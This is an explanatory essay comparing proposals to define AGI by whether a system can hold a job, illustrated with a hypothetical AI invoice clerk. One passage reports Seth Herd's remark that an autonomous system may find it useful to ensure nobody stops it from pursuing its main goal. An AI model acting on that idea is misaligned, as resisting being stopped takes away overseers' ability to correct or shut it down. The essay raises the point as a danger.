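# Defining autonomous AGI by how a system works as an employee: memory, learning on the job and performance reviews

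## The difference between a prompted tool and an employee

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's, but authors disagree about what such a system would have to do. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by an organisation that tests AI models, starts with the common one, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also cites a 1997 definition that required AI to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. METR itself reserves the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, "including complex, months-long projects".

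A system can answer very hard questions one at a time and still be unable to hold a job, because a job continues after each question is answered. Some researchers and commentators would therefore reserve the term AGI for a system that can fill a role as an employee does, by keeping track of the work over months, getting better at it, and acting without a new instruction at every step. "Autonomous AGI" is a convenient label for such a system, though the criteria come from several authors, not all of whom use it. Other researchers think intelligence shouldn't be measured by employment at all.

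### An invoice clerk for three months

A wholesaler might take on an AI system as its invoice clerk from March through May. The clerk would compare each supplier invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, enter it in the accounts, and either approve it for payment or hold it.

When the system is used as a prompted tool, someone in the accounts office opens a session, uploads an invoice with its order, and types an instruction to check them against each other. The system reports that the supplier has billed for twelve cartons where the wholesaler ordered ten. It may well do this faster and more accurately than anyone in the office. But when someone opens a new session the next morning to check another invoice from the same supplier, the system has no record of the first. It also does no work until someone uploads an invoice and tells it what to do.

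A person in the same post books a haulier's pallet deposit as an expense in March. Her manager explains that the wholesaler gets the money back when it returns the pallets, so deposits belong in a separate account. In April she books the pallet deposits correctly without a reminder, and does the same with a drinks supplier's deposits on crates, which the manager never mentioned. By then she also knows that one packaging firm tends to bill for whole orders when it has delivered only part of them, so she checks its delivery notes first. In May she notices that a supplier's bank details have changed, which can be a sign of fraud, and without being asked she phones the supplier before releasing the payment.

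Those three months illustrate the three criteria. In April the clerk still remembered March's correction. The equivalent for an AI system is persistent context, meaning information about past work that stays available from one session to the next, by whatever means. She learned on the job when she applied a rule about pallets to crates, a case her manager had not covered. Researchers call this kind of lasting improvement "continual learning", but they disagree about whether stored notes count as learning or only changes inside the model do. She acted independently when she found the problem herself and chose a sensible next step, which was to telephone and not pay.

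A system could meet any one of these criteria and fail the others. It might store the manager's correction word for word and still book the crate deposits as an expense. A program that opens the mailbox at six every morning runs without being prompted, but it could repeat the March mistake every day.

### Why the tool starts afresh

The AI systems discussed here are language models. Training sets a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The company running the model normally leaves the weights fixed after training, so a correction a manager types on Tuesday doesn't change the model her staff use on Wednesday.

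The correction does have an effect within a single session, because it is in the context window, the text and other data that the model can take into account at one time. A new session starts with a new window, so the correction can only matter in April if something stores it and puts it in the new window.

That something is usually the harness, the software around the model. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its parts as prompt assembly, tool access, memory management and error recovery. At the wholesaler, the harness would fetch the invoices from the mailbox, connect the model to the accounting program, save a file of notes about suppliers, and place the relevant notes in the context window each morning. Much of what separates a tool from a clerk can therefore be added without changing the weights. The harness also makes it harder to say what the model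 itself can do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that one model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the same puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the set-up let it retain.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thinks it matters little where a system's memory is stored. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he argued that what counts is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and he said that simply writing notes in a scratchpad had worked surprisingly well. His interviewer wondered whether AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Written guidance can apparently also hold a capable system back. Brockman said that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly built up "skills" that show its models the company's way of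 doing things, and that a number of these now make its newest model perform worse.

### Two ways of marking the work

The usual way to measure an AI system is a task benchmark, a fixed set of separate tasks with a scoring rule. The system normally starts each task afresh. A benchmark for the wholesaler might consist of five hundred old invoices and an answer key. It would be cheap to run, and every system would face the same invoices. Starting afresh makes the scores comparable, but it also removes most of the difference between the clerk in March and the clerk in April. The benchmark could include a crate deposit, but the question would have to supply the rule for booking it, or the system would have to guess.

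Benchmarks have moved somewhat closer to real work. Business Standard describes several that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. These benchmarks require a system to keep pursuing a goal through many decisions and corrections. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps, it scored 41.4 per cent. Such tasks are much closer to office work than exam questions are, but a 40-minute task is still much shorter than an employee's first day.

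People who favour the employee standard propose to assess AI systems roughly as firms assess staff, through performance reviews. In these reviews, a manager repeatedly assesses work done in a role over weeks or months against goals set beforehand, and gives the worker feedback. The wholesaler's manager might ask in March for no double payments and fewer than one wrong entry in two hundred. At the end of April she would check whether March's mistakes had come back. At the end of May she would look at the problems the clerk had raised and count the false alarms. The drawbacks are that the review takes three months, it covers one job at one firm, and a different manager might mark the same work differently.

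### What makes a definition operational

A definition is operational if people who disagree about what the word means could apply it and get the same answer. To do that, they need to know what to observe, who judges, what to compare the system with, and how well it must perform.

Alan Turing's 1950 test is the standard example, and Brockman cited it in the Stratechery interview as a way to sidestep the question of what intelligence is. A human judge converses with a machine and another human, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell the two apart. Someone who thinks this is a poor test of intelligence would still know how to run it.

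OpenAI's own definition is harder to use as a test. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this into breadth, across many kinds of work, and autonomy, doing the work without a person directing each action. The Charter's definition is one of the closest of the well-known ones to the idea of an employee, but it leaves much undefined.

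The Charter's definition leaves open what to observe. A system that beats the clerk on every invoice and one that beats her over three months might both "outperform" her, but they are very different systems. The comparison is just as loose, since "humans" could mean the average clerk, the best one, or a clerk who has AI tools of her own. The threshold, "most", could refer to most occupations, hours or wages. Physical work presumably counts too, which would make the Charter's bar different from METR's. There is also no designated judge to decide whether a system meets the definition.

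Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, described another difficulty to Information Age. What counts as economically valuable, she said, depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, the threshold could change even if the AI stayed the same.

The Charter's definition of AGI may suffice for a mission statement, but OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer one for their contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces a provision under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold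 has little to do with autonomy, since a prompted tool with enough paying customers could reach it.

In the next version of the agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would go on sharing revenue until the panel did so (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement did not specify what evidence the panel would examine. In April 2026, the companies amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) described its payments to Microsoft as running through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause is no longer in effect. A day earlier, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), had restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but he did not define AGI.

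The employee standard, "can hold a job", also requires choosing a job, a manager, a comparison and a pass mark. Its advantage is that firms already make all four choices, however roughly, each time they decide whether to keep an employee.

### The claims of September 2026

The question became pressing when prominent people in the industry began to say that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that train these models, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026).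 In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. It observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. It then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's to Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. For Turing's test it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but the Society did not credit Astra with the proof, because a more capable internal model had generated it and Astra had formalised and verified it.

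According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. It found no comparable evidence for some of the proposed abilities. This gap in the testing does not prove that Astra would fail.

Others have since reached the opposite verdict, or declined to give one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* treats Astra as an early form of AGI. The research firm's criteria are learning, collaboration and tool-building, but according to Diario TI, its analysts concede that the learning they observed lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is still unreliable. In the wholesaler's office, such a system would start every morning with only what it knew in early March. Forrester also complains that critics keep raising the bar. Its example is Gary Marcus, a longstanding sceptic,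 who had accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus does have a threshold of his own, which he drew up with Miles Brundage. They would take success on at least eight of ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. An explicit test thus shifts the dispute to where the pass mark should be, which at least concerns something people can check.

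Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported, and said that a declaration of AGI would have no significance.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, came closer than most to testing AI as an employee. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most actual jobs, which combine computer work with many other tasks. He judged Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, "almost" there by that measure. He also told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects, read the public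 agendas of 201 local governments, and began to set up scheduled tasks. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor service, and he doubts that the model could yet run a business consistently on its own.

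## The case for defining AGI by the ability to hold a job

The proposal to test machines by employment is older than today's language models. Most tests of AI measure one part of what a worker does, such as answering questions or writing code, so people have to guess whether a system could do the whole job. An employer can tell from the work itself. If the wholesaler's invoice clerk forgets corrections, waits for instructions at every step or can't cope with a new kind of deposit, payments go wrong and somebody notices. A job therefore tests memory, learning and independence together, on work that nobody designed as a test. The blog post *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that people should now ask whether AI can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think.

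### Jobs in place of conversation

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed his employment test in a 2005 paper as a replacement for the Turing test. In a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he argues that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their jobs. To pass his test, a program must therefore be able to perform the jobs people ordinarily perform. On his reasoning, a convincing conversation would show only that a machine can do one of the many things people do.

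Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. He printed a sample of 22, which includes financial examiner, paralegal and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Some of these jobs take years of training, while others take almost none. Many also involve physical work, which Nilsson's definition covers but METR's excludes.

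Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform. He expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs. A fraction is more informative than the "most" in OpenAI's Charter, but if each job title counts once, "geographer" weighs as much as "retail salesperson". Someone, presumably the employer, also has to decide what is acceptable.

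A few years later, in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed the employment test and Turing's test as the two ways to know whether a computational system is intelligent. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he had also softened the employment test by allowing that it could be whether we are able to automate a job, even if nobody has done so. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change also helps because employers keep people on for reasons of law, price and custom that have little to do with what a machine can do.

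MIRI leaned towards Nilsson's test as a working definition and suggested running it by drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI conceded that this is a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass them all. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a general intelligence, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, should be able to train itself much faster. On this argument, the long list is fair because a general intelligence can learn. However, a vocational exam only shows who is fit to start a job, and a clerk who passed a bookkeeping exam in March could still book the pallet deposits wrongly until the end of May.

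A larger gap in the employment test is that, as Nilsson worded it, a collection of 1,500 narrow programs could pass, each built for one job and useless at the rest. MIRI described something similar, a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs but can't necessarily carry what it learns from one domain to another. It also noted that researchers have often mistaken a single hard skill for general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but machines have since beaten the best players without being good at much else. Google's driverless car relied on engineers who had first mapped the roads with high precision. Driving is a job, so a system can succeed at a real job with methods that don't help with any other. The employment standard is much more convincing if one system has to take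 up several jobs that nobody specially prepared it for.

Others have described one or two demanding roles instead of a long list. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who calls the question of what an AGI must do "murky", tried to clarify it by describing two agents that do real work. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would need to design products, negotiate with manufacturers, arrange deliveries and run the marketing. A person would approve some steps and open the bank account.

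Suleyman's test is attractive because the account balance decides the result, so no judge has to form an opinion. Mollick's attempt to have Claude Fable 5.2 launch a business was similar, with a far lower target. But a balance is a rough guide to competence. Most capable shopkeepers would fail to multiply their money tenfold in a few months, and a poor manager might do it with one lucky product. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was open about wanting to find out what the machine can do rather than whether it is intelligent as such.

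### Why the abilities belong together

In *Real AGI*, a post that other writers were citing by September 2024, Seth Herd proposes using the term for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". Herd has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades. His definition offers an answer to critics who might say that memory, learning and independence are separate features, and that a definition of AGI shouldn't depend on which features a company has added to its product. He defines reasoning as the ability to trade thinking time for accuracy, and reflection as the ability to think about one's own thinking. An autonomous system acts without close direction and sets its own subgoals. Learning has to be continuous and come from ongoing experience. "Entity" is meant to suggest a whole mind and not a tool.

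Herd argues that full generality already implies most of this list. People can think about any topic with some success, including their own thinking, and this reflection lets them decide where more thought would help. Some topics won't be covered by what they have already learned, so they have to keep learning. Finding useful new information almost requires looking for it, which takes some autonomy.

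He then argues that the abilities strengthen one another. A system can store the results of slow reasoning and reason faster with strategies it has already learned. The wholesaler's clerk might spend an hour working out why one packaging firm's totals never match its deliveries. If she remembers the answer, the same check takes a minute the next month, and she has time to look into a suspicious change of bank details. A system that reasons as well as she does but has no memory would spend the hour again on every invoice. A system with an excellent memory but poor reasoning might store a wrong explanation and apply it for months.

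If Herd is right, separate scores for reasoning, memory and independence could be badly misleading about how a system performs when it has all of them at once. This is probably the best reason to assess performance in a whole job. But he bases the claim mainly on an analogy with the brain, and in the post he doesn't measure how much one ability improves another or propose a test.

He does set out what kinds of learning he has in mind. Humans have at least four, by his count, and he matches each to something in systems built on language models:

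- Working memory corresponds to the context window.
- Gradual learning of facts and habits would correspond to updating the weights from experience.
- Memory of particular events corresponds to searching through stored text, which he thought existing systems did poorly.
- Learning from reward would correspond to continued training on feedback while the system is in use.

He judged that the systems of the time had "one and a fraction" of the four.

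Commenters mostly disputed Herd's claim that engineers could add the missing abilities fairly easily. One expected the connections between the parts to be a bottleneck, because the system would have to learn them. Herd agreed that this kind of work can be painful. He had taken part in two major projects to connect the components of a cognitive architecture, and called the experience a nightmare. But he thought language models made success more likely because they are already general enough to control the other parts. Current harnesses support his claim for tools and stored notes, but they don't yet show that learning through the weights will be as easy to add.

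Another commenter found the definition useful but asked Herd not to attach it to "AGI" because the term already had too many definitions. Herd considered these additions dangerous as well as useful, and remarked that a useful subgoal for an autonomous system is to make sure nobody stops it from working on its main goal.

### Would anyone hire it?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the employee standard in practical terms to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has argued that AI is held back mainly by its inability to learn on the job. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that people should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern" they would hire. He asked when Patel would prefer to give his own employees' work to an agent such as Claude or Codex.

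The question is useful because people who answer "not yet" can usually give reasons. Karpathy's were that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of media, were bad at using a computer and couldn't learn continually, so you couldn't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. Less than a year later, Astra's score for computer use showed that part of his list was already out of date. His complaint about memory is harder to settle with a benchmark.

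He also described working with these agents on nanochat, a programming project of his own. They were good at routine code of the kind that appears all over the internet. But he had arranged nanochat in an unusual way, and the agents kept misunderstanding it because they expected the usual arrangement. An employer would recognise the problem, because every firm has habits that outsiders find odd. A clerk who knew accountancy well would still soon be in trouble if she kept booking deposits the way most other firms do.

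Willison, a programmer, prefers a less demanding definition of "agent" as a system that runs tools in a loop. He wrote that coding agents of this kind had already arrived in 2025, but that agents that learn continually and replace people definitely hadn't. Some of the argument about whether agents "work" is therefore about which definition people are using. Karpathy himself gave a reason to be cautious about comparing agents to employees. He likened language models to ghosts more than to animals, because they come from imitating human text and not from evolution. He thought developers could and should make them somewhat more animal-like, but a language model might be well worth using even if it never resembles an intern.

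Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, says in the company's *Toward a Definition of AGI* that we will have AGI when "it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He compares AI to a child who gradually learns to tolerate longer separations from its parents. Early coding assistants stopped after completing a line, but by the time he wrote, agents could run for 5 to 20 minutes at a stretch.

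Shipper likes this criterion because anyone can observe whether people leave their agents on. He also says the threshold is irreversible. He thinks the standard for passing older tests keeps changing. Ten years earlier he would have taken GPT-4 for a human, but now he could tell it was an AI by asking it to build a website. He thinks OpenAI's definition has a similar problem because people will keep inventing new kinds of valuable work that they do together with AI.

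He expects an agent that people never turn off to have five abilities. It would learn without prompting, manage its memories (including what to forget), stick to goals for weeks or months, contact its user when necessary, and be reliable enough to leave alone. He deliberately sets no technical standard for any of them, reasoning that if people keep the agent running, it must have all five to some extent.

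That inference is doubtful. One reader, Stefan Wirth, pointed out that servers and fridges are always on too. If computing became cheap enough, it would make sense to leave a mediocre agent watching the wholesaler's mailbox all night, and the wholesaler might turn it off if prices rose again. The threshold could therefore be reversible, and crossing it might depend more on the cost of chips than on intelligence. Wirth suggested also requiring that the agent know when it has reached its limits and needs help from a human, a requirement that would suit an employee well.

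Sequoia Capital's *2026* declares that AGI is already here. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, writes "We are investors" and disclaims any authority to give a technical definition. It instead defines AGI as the ability to figure things out. One test, which it credits to Sarah Guo, is whether you can hire an agent. The essay then lists products that it says work as a law firm's associate, a recruiter or a security tester. Sequoia invests in technology companies, so it has an obvious interest in a definition that products already on sale can meet.

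In Sequoia's main example, a founder asks an agent to recruit someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent starts with LinkedIn, finds that it can't tell from job titles who is good, and turns to videos of conference talks. It narrows more than 50 speakers to those with a real following on Twitter, then looks for people who have been posting less in recent months. After 31 minutes, it has one candidate and a draft email.

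An agent that did this would be impressive, and it would have chosen most of the steps itself. But the story stops before the candidate replies. An employer would want to know whether she was interested, whether the founder hired her, and whether the agent learned anything that improved its next search. Sequoia acknowledges that agents still lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and it estimates that they can work reliably for about 30 minutes. The example therefore supports a claim about independence over half an hour, which is much less than the word "hire" implies.

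### A job the developers haven't seen

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, thinks companies that claim AGI is close usually do so by setting a low bar. He worries that students avoid whole fields because of such claims, and that chief executives make investments on false assumptions. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, published at the start of January, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that works like a short period of employment:

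1. The subject, which is either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance.
3. The subject goes through some training, for example as a call-centre operator.
4. The subject does the work, for example by taking calls, and receives feedback along the way.
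5. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The secrecy matters because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published test set. A fixed set also covers only a narrow part of intelligence. Ng's test lets the judge ask anything, as Turing's did, but does not require the program to pass as human. Ng notes that in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which is not a useful skill in a job.

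At the wholesaler, a judge could explain pallet deposits on Monday, correct a wrong entry on Tuesday and add some crate deposits without warning on Thursday. This would expose a system that can't apply the correction to a new case. But a few days can't show whether the system would still remember the rule months later. If all the instructions and feedback fit into one context window, a system might even pass without any memory between sessions.

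Ng leaves the number of judges and jobs to the organiser. If the test used only one job, a system that could do half the jobs judges might think of would pass half the time. He also doesn't specify how close a system must come to the human's performance, or whether the judge should know which subject is the machine. The test doesn't account for cost or speed either, so it measures whether a system can do a job as well as a person, but not whether it is worth hiring. A system that matched the clerk at five times her salary would pass, but the wholesaler wouldn't want it. The wholesaler might hire a system that made slightly more mistakes and cost almost nothing, even though it would fail the test.

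Ng would be content if every system failed, because that would calm the hype and make an investment bubble less likely. He thinks a developer whose system passed would have built something very valuable.

### Putting numbers on the employee

The most formal proposal is Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (17 November 2025), whose title refers to a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from fixed automation at 0 to full AGI at 4 and superintelligence at 5. He prefers to define AGI by results rather than by comparison with human cognition, a position close to that of people who want to judge AI as an employee.

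He scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of its picture of the world, and economic throughput. For each axis, the evaluator chooses a low anchor, such as a well-tuned agent built on a single language model, and a high anchor, such as a team of experts. The score is the system's position between the two, and anything at or below the low anchor gets 0.

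The memory score has two halves. For the first, the evaluator measures how performance declines as days pass and fits the curve q₀ × e^(−λΔ), where q₀ is the initial quality, Δ is the number of days and λ is the rate of forgetting. The score for this half is e^(−λ/λₘₐₓ), where λₘₐₓ is the highest rate the evaluator will tolerate. A system that never forgets gets 1. A system whose performance halves in the shortest acceptable time gets 0.37, and one that takes twice as long gets 0.61. The second half measures how many recorded facts the system can retrieve. The evaluator averages the two halves and then applies the anchors.

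Self-revision covers changes that a system makes to its own model, rules or way of working. The evaluator tests the system on held-back tasks before and after a change, and tests a frozen copy alongside it. In Chojecki's example, a system adds a new index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The system gets credit only for the extra improvement of 0.04. Chojecki multiplies this by the share of the proposing, implementing and checking that the system did itself. With a share of 0.9 the result is 0.036, and if the target for total improvement is 0.10, the revision scores 0.36 before the anchors are applied. Similarly, a clerk who reorganised the supplier files would get credit only for improvement that wouldn't have happened anyway, and less credit if the idea was her manager's.

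The autonomy score is cruder because it is the average number of actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap, whether or not they were sensible. A fixed script can score 0.95, as Chojecki's description of level 0 shows, so the other axes have to show whether the system did anything worthwhile.

To combine the axes, Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, where an ordinary average would add them and divide. The difference shows up when a system is very uneven. Suppose a system for office work scores 0.95 on eight axes and 0.01 on memory, with physical action left out and equal weights for the rest:

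- The ordinary average is (8 × 0.95 + 0.01) ÷ 9, or about 0.85.
- The geometric mean is (0.95⁸ × 0.01)^(1/9), or about 0.57.

An average of 0.85 would suggest an excellent clerk, but this one forgets almost everything overnight, so even the index of 0.57 seems too high. Chojecki therefore adds a second version of the index that penalizes uneven scores. By default, it multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. Here the multiplier is the square root of 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.10, which lowers the index to about 0.06.

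The levels also have minimum scores that a high average can't offset. The forgetful clerk would fail even level 2, which requires 0.5 for memory. Level 3, which Chojecki calls "Baby AGI", requires a system to remember a project for at least 30 days. It must also find and install a new kind of tool that improves its performance, and the improvement must disappear when the evaluator removes the tool. Full AGI requires at least 0.90 for autonomy, generality and planning, 0.85 for memory and 0.60 for self-revision. It must also deliver finished work at a cost competitive with expert teams and keep its abilities as websites and software libraries change, without human repairs.

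These precise numbers depend on anchors, which Chojecki asks evaluators to publish but doesn't set for any real collection of tasks. The choice of anchors matters because a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. A system that excels on eight axes but is exactly at the low anchor on the ninth would score zero.

He says the paper is theoretical. He tested no real agents, and his illustrative simulation uses synthetic numbers. He also describes a set of benchmarks but did not build them. One, ProjForge, would resemble a probationary period. A system would spend 30 days building and maintaining a small software product and writing weekly release notes, while bugs came in and the software it relied on changed.

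The paper also proves that a level 3 system will become superintelligent in finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that every score below its threshold keeps rising by at least some minimum amount for each unit of resources the system spends. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that every score eventually reaches its threshold. The proof doesn't address the harder question of whether real systems would keep improving this way.

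### The proposals side by side

The table compares what each proposal would require of the wholesaler's AI clerk. "In practice" means that the proposal doesn't directly require an ability, but a system would be unlikely to succeed without it.

| Proposal | Is memory required? | Is learning required? | Is independence required? | Who judges? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | In practice, for many jobs | In practice, for many jobs | In practice | Unclear, presumably employers | No fixed period |
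| Suleyman's business test | In practice | In practice | Yes, with some human approvals | Nobody; the account balance decides | A few months |
| Herd's *Real AGI* | Yes, as a part of learning | Yes, continuously | Yes | No judge | No fixed period |
| Karpathy's employee or intern, as quoted by Willison | Yes | Yes | In practice | The person who would hire it | No fixed period |
| Shipper's always-on agent, in Every | Yes | Yes, without prompting | Yes | Users, when they choose to leave it on | Indefinitely |
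| Sequoia Capital's "hire an agent" | Only within a task | Only within a task | Yes | The customer | About half an hour in its main example |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Yes, for a few days | Yes, from training and feedback | In practice, as for a remote worker | A judge who designs the job | Several days |
| Chojecki's level 4 | Yes, at least 0.85 | Yes, at least 0.60 for self-revision | Yes, at least 0.90 | An evaluator with fixed formulas | At least 30 days for memory, from level 3 |

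## The case for measuring general intelligence apart from employment

All of these proposals judge a system by the work it does, but whether someone can do a job depends on more than intelligence. A clerk who loses her post because the wholesaler closes is just as intelligent the next day. Automatic exchanges took over the work of telephone operators without being intelligent. Many researchers would therefore measure intelligence separately from employment. Some test the abilities that lie behind the work, while others argue that a system can be generally intelligent even if it never acts on its own. Still others think the word AGI has become too vague to be worth defining and would rather predict specific events.

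### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, including Gary Marcus, is one of the most cited attempts to measure general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rose and fell together. If people who do well at one memory task also tend to do well at another, the two tasks probably draw on a common ability. The theory groups many narrow abilities of this kind under a few broad ones, and most of the intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some extent.

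The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total and divided into narrower abilities. The domain for reasoning about new problems, for example, assigns four points to induction, two to deduction, two to working out what other people believe, one to planning and one to adapting to feedback. An evaluator sets tasks for each ability, decides how many points the system has earned and adds them up. A total of 100 means AGI. The paper describes the tasks and gives examples but doesn't fix a set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore have no single answer key to train on, but two evaluators may arrive at different totals, which the paper accepts.

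The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, next to those of an imaginary system that is perfect at everything except storing new memories.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
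| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 90 |

The total more than doubled in two years, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. To earn those points, a system might have to summarise the end of a draft it read yesterday, or format a balance sheet to a standard someone explained earlier in the week. This domain includes applying a person's corrections "consistently and unprompted over time", as the wholesaler's clerk did with pallet deposits in April. The authors think that long context windows and search tools hide this gap without closing it.

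Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a form of "amnesia". In the wholesaler's office it would read and calculate flawlessly, then book pallet deposits as an expense every morning until someone corrected it again. The ability to apply corrections is part of a group worth four points, so a system that lacked only that group would be a bad clerk but score 96. Planning and adapting to feedback are worth one point each, so a system that could do neither could in theory score 98, though it would probably lose other points because the abilities depend on one another.

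A good clerk could also score lower than the forgetful one. A system with no hearing or voice would lose all ten points for auditory processing and two for auditory working memory, so it could score at most 88. It could still handle nearly all the wholesaler's invoices, but someone else would have to phone the supplier about the changed bank details.

*A Definition of AGI* is meant to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and does not try to predict employment. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. It also points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. It weights abilities equally to favour breadth, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. Because a total can mislead, it recommends publishing the whole profile, where an employer would immediately notice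 a zero for any ability. On Chojecki's index, that zero would reduce the whole score to zero.

Even the full profile would not show an employer whether the system takes initiative. None of the ten domains covers starting work without an instruction, so a system could score 100 and still do nothing until prompted. The standard is also harder than it sounds for the abilities it does cover, because a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every domain. That is more than a college degree implies, and many competent employees would fall short.

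In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a year's worth of newer models had no official scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. He also guessed that a score of 100 per cent wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities would be hard to test.

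### Percentiles from a sample of adults

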